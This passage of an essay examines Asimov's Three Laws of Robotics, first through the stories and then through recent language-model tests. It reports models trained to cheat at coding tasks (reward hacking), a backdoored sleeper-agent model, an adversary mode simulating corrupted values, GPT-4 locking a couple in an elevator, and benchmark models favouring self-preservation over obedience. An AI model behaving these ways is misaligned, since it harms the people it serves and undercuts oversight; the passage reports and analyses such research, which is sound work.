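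Even the best invented case can't show how often a rule will fail. Suppose robots carry out a billion orders and the Laws go wrong in thirty of them. A writer looking for plots would choose those thirty, and in his collected stories the Laws would go wrong every time. If they went wrong in thirty million, he would still need only thirty, and the book could be the same. So the stories can't show whether the robots are very safe or too dangerous to use.

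We can't judge whether the Laws work by counting the robots that cause no harm, because Asimov invented those robots too. Solaria, for example, has about 200 million robots, and Baley investigates one murder and two attempts there, which would be an excellent safety record if the robots were real.

There is some evidence that fiction favors stories in which machines make bad decisions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compared machines' decisions in six works, including "Runaround", *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with human judgments. The decisions agreed with those judgments only 21.2% of the time, while random answers would have agreed about half the time. This is more likely because sensible decisions make dull plots than because the machines were badly designed. Sermanet and colleagues themselves warn that the need to entertain may steer fiction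 away from the ordinary problems of real robots.

Clarke's conclusion therefore depends on what "reliably" means. If a reliable rule must work in every case, one good counterexample is enough, and Asimov supplies several. Engineers usually mean something weaker, calling a fuse reliable if it fails rarely enough for the job, but the stories give no failure rate to judge by that standard.

Even a low failure rate might not be good enough. If a million robots each took a hundred orders a day and the Laws failed once in ten million orders, there would be ten failures every day. Whether that was acceptable would depend on how serious a typical failure was, such as a bent control bar or a death.

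Failures also become more common when somebody is looking for them. Leebig, like Asimov when he writes, searches the orders a robot might receive for one that gets around the First Law. Once Leebig finds one, he can use it as often as he likes. Most orders are harmless, but that offers little protection against someone like him, and Clarke's collection of gaps becomes a good reason to distrust the Laws.

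It is harder to accept that any set of rules would fail just because Asimov's Laws do. Gaps are easy to find in three short sentences with no definitions, and a gap in one rule is often a reason to write a better one. Clarke's longer list makes it plausible that repairs create new gaps. But he doesn't show that the new gaps must be as serious as the old ones, and the stories can't show it either, because Asimov hardly ever let his engineers revise the Laws and try again.

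### Guaranteed rescues and perfect brains

The defense of the Laws has a similar weakness, because Asimov chose how the trouble ended as well as the trouble itself. Powell's plan works because Speedy comes to his senses in time, and Nestor 10 gives itself away by taking two steps. A few seconds' difference would have left Powell dead and Nestor 10 aboard the ship. Asimov wanted to use these characters again, and *I, Robot* introduces Calvin at seventy-five, so readers know from the start that no robot will kill her before that age.

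The two sides' evidence is unequal. Any reader can check a gap in the wording of the Laws, but a rescue succeeds only because Asimov says it does. The claim that the safeguards mostly hold is about how often they work, which a collection of stories can't establish or refute, however the stories end.

The stories also assume that the engineers have built the Laws into the brain correctly. Somebody may shorten or strengthen a Law on purpose, but in the main cases no robot lacks one because of a factory mistake. Even in "Liar!", the accident that lets Herbie read minds leaves the First Law untouched. In "Lenny", a production accident badly damages a robot's understanding without removing its Laws.

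Real factories would need extraordinary precision to achieve this. If each of the 75,234 operations that go into a brain like Herbie's had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the First Law, about 7% of brains would leave the factory with a spoiled one. To keep that below one brain in a million, the chance of a mistake in each operation would have to be less than about one in 75 billion. (Asimov could reply that a brain with a spoiled Law wouldn't work at all, as Gloria's father believes, but that only assumes another perfect safeguard.)

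Machines also wear out, and people adjust them. Clarke points to "The Machine That Won the War" (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, October 1961), in which a giant computer supposedly directs a war. Enemy action has reduced the quality of its data, and there are too few experienced people to maintain it. Each of the managers responsible has secretly adjusted its data or processing by intuition. The same neglect and tampering could ruin a robot built with the Laws, although the computer itself has no conflict between Laws to resolve.

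None of this refutes Asimov's modest claim of 1964. But the stories don't show that the Laws would mostly hold in use, and Clarke is right that anyone who relied on their wording alone would face large gaps.

### The Laws as instructions to a language model

For a long time nobody could test the Laws on a real machine. In 2009, roboticists pointed out that the Laws are in English and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" Language models have since made such a test easier to attempt. They learn from huge amounts of text and can respond to instructions in ordinary words, so a researcher can put the Laws at the top of the prompt, the text the model receives.

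Researchers at Google DeepMind did this in March 2025. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a constitution. They tested many of them on a set of questions that they named the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some questions come from photographs of homes and offices, which the researchers edited to add dangers, and others from hospital reports of injuries. A third group consists of dilemmas, which they compare to Speedy's conflict in "Runaround". (Their summary of the story turns the selenium into fuel and sends the human toward the same danger as the robot, when Powell actually walks into the sunlight.)

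In a typical question, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child beside it and crush the trash. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, has to decide whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. The researchers count the answer as correct if it matches human raters' judgment of the instruction.

They then repeated the test in an "adversary" mode, with an extra prompt telling the model that its sense of good and bad is reversed but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. This is meant to show how much protection the rules provide if the model's own values are corrupted.

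SciFi-Benchmark, from the same month, uses the same model and the same two modes. Its questions come from situations in science fiction, and its main results cover 189 possible answers that all the human raters agreed on.

| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| The Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
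| The Three Laws after one round of amendment | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction and amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Random answers | 53.0% | 51.2% | 52.4% | 51.3% |

In normal mode, the Three Laws hardly change models' scores on the ASIMOV Benchmark. In the part based on hospital injuries, they lower Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raise GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. That part has only 163 human labels, so each difference amounts to a few answers.

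The Laws help more on SciFi-Benchmark, where the number of correct answers rises from 150 to 172 (91.0%). But an instruction to do what is best for humanity also scores 91.0%, and a version of the Hippocratic oath scores 93.7%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to Asimov's rules. Some of it may not come from rules at all, since asking whether an answer is desirable is, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, vaguer than asking whether it violates a constitution.

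The same problem affects the large difference in adversary mode. A model with no constitution has only its reversed values to follow, so it is bound to do badly. Comparing the Laws with other rules is more informative. The 128 generated rules do much better than the Laws, though they total about 309,000 characters, more than 800 times the length of the Three Laws.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest that bad values have less influence on a model when its rules are specific. A model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area without making a moral judgment. But to apply the First Law, it has to decide what counts as harm, and a model with reversed values may get this wrong.

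The amended Laws seem to support this. A language model looks for cases where a rule would go wrong and rewrites the rule to cover them. In one example, a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human being, so the rewritten First Law requires it to minimize harm. One round of rewriting produces the best normal-mode score on SciFi-Benchmark, 95.8%, but in adversary mode the score drops to 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. Minimizing harm takes more judgment than obeying a flat ban, so the change probably helps when the model's judgment is good and hurts when it is bad. On the ASIMOV Benchmark, however, the amended Laws do slightly worse in normal mode too.

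A much smaller test used seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, such as running into a pedestrian. A model with the Three Laws plus the Zeroth Law as its constitution caught five of them. With the same supporting prompts but no constitution, it caught all seven. This doesn't show that the Laws were needed, though seven cases are too few to conclude that they do harm.

All these tests measure whether a model can judge a described action as people would, not what a robot would do when it had to act. None of the scores in the table shows whether the model applied the Laws in the right order. A model wrote the science fiction questions from memory, without reading the texts, and sometimes got the plots wrong. Only three people rated the answers, and leaving out the ones they disagreed on probably made the test easier.

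### The Laws as a self-check during training

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the Laws to change a model instead of just instructing it. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to cheat at programming tasks can make it behave unethically in unrelated conversations. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat in this way, but added what he calls a conscience:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads an answer and decides whether it violates the Three Laws.
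2. If it does, the copy writes a better answer that complies with them.
3. Training then pushes the model toward the better answer and away from the original, while it continues to learn the programming task.

A larger model scored the results on 24 harmless questions, with 100 as the best possible score. Over five runs, the models with the conscience averaged 91 and those without it averaged 85. The best of four rival methods averaged 90. The model learned to cheat at programming equally well with or without the conscience, and the extra step lengthened training by only about 3%.

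The scores are hard to interpret because the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to perfectly acceptable answers it disagreed with. A six-point difference could therefore include some differences of opinion. The second-place method is also too close for the result to show a clear advantage for this one.

Kolář then replaced the Three Laws with other tests. One added the Zeroth Law, another was whether the answer fitted the teachings of Jesus, and a third was what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. He found that the choice of test made a negligible difference. This suggests that the model had already learned fairly well what people consider unethical, and that any sensible question was enough to make it apply what it had learned.

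### Newer tests

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model interpreting the Laws in a surprising way. In a conversation with the researchers, GPT-4 has the Three Laws and controls an elevator. It has heard that a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seem not to know this ask to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locks them in to keep them safe. After the researchers tell it that some time has passed, it lets them out, reasoning that keeping them there would now do more harm than good.

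GPT-4 could defend both decisions under the First Law, because the inaction clause requires a robot to protect people and confinement can hurt them. He and his colleagues use the example to argue that following a written rule depends on interpretation as well as the text. A single conversation, like one of Asimov's plots, can show that this happens but not how often.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the models no rules. It put twelve models in the position of androids in the video game *Detroit: Become Human* and scored their choices for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. These three measures come from the Laws, but the benchmark dropped the ranking because of the conflicts it can cause. A score above 0.5 means that a model's choices favored that quality more than they went against it.

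Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.5 for harmlessness, and eleven scored below 0.5 for obedience. Eleven also scored higher for self-preservation than for obedience, which looks like the Second and Third Laws in reverse order. But the scores don't all come from the same choices, and the game includes scenes of domestic violence, where a decent person might disobey too. The scores therefore don't prove that a model would save itself rather than obey a reasonable order to take a risk.

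In a related test, every model almost always sacrificed an android to save a human. When the only way to get information needed for human safety was to shoot another android, seven of the twelve models usually refused. Asimov's Laws would not allow this refusal, because they require a robot to protect humans but not other robots. Li and colleagues also found that three-quarters of the models behaved significantly differently in the game than in a text-only version of the same situation. A good score on a written test may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do in a richer setting.

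*Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, reports that another study of four models suggests the First Law may guide their ethical decisions. The researchers compared the models' answers to dilemmas with people's answers. A strong reluctance to cause harm would fit many other moral codes as well as the First Law, so answers alone can't show that a model is following Asimov's rule.

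### Written instructions and built-in Laws

Asimov's robots can't set aside the Laws built into their brains, but a constitution in a prompt is only one influence on a language model's output, along with the model's training and the rest of the prompt. Anyone who controls the prompt can also delete the Laws or add instructions that undermine them.

A model may also break a rule it has been given. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models written limits for a robot, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely handle. The models broke the limits in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. They made the most mistakes about what a gripper could hold, so the problem was probably mainly that they misjudged the objects rather than ignored the limits, and building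 the limits in more firmly wouldn't correct that.

Because of these differences, the tests can't settle whether Asimov's Laws would work as he imagined them. If a model with the Laws in its prompt does something harmful, a defender can say it never really had the Laws. If it behaves well, a critic can point out that it behaves nearly as well with different rules or none.

Kolář's method comes closer to building the Laws in, because it alters the model itself and the result no longer depends on the prompt. But it corrects only behavior that the conscience detects. He tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger set off its bad behavior. Before the trigger, the conscience flagged nothing, so the hidden behavior remained. After the trigger, the conscience flagged the bad answers and training corrected them.
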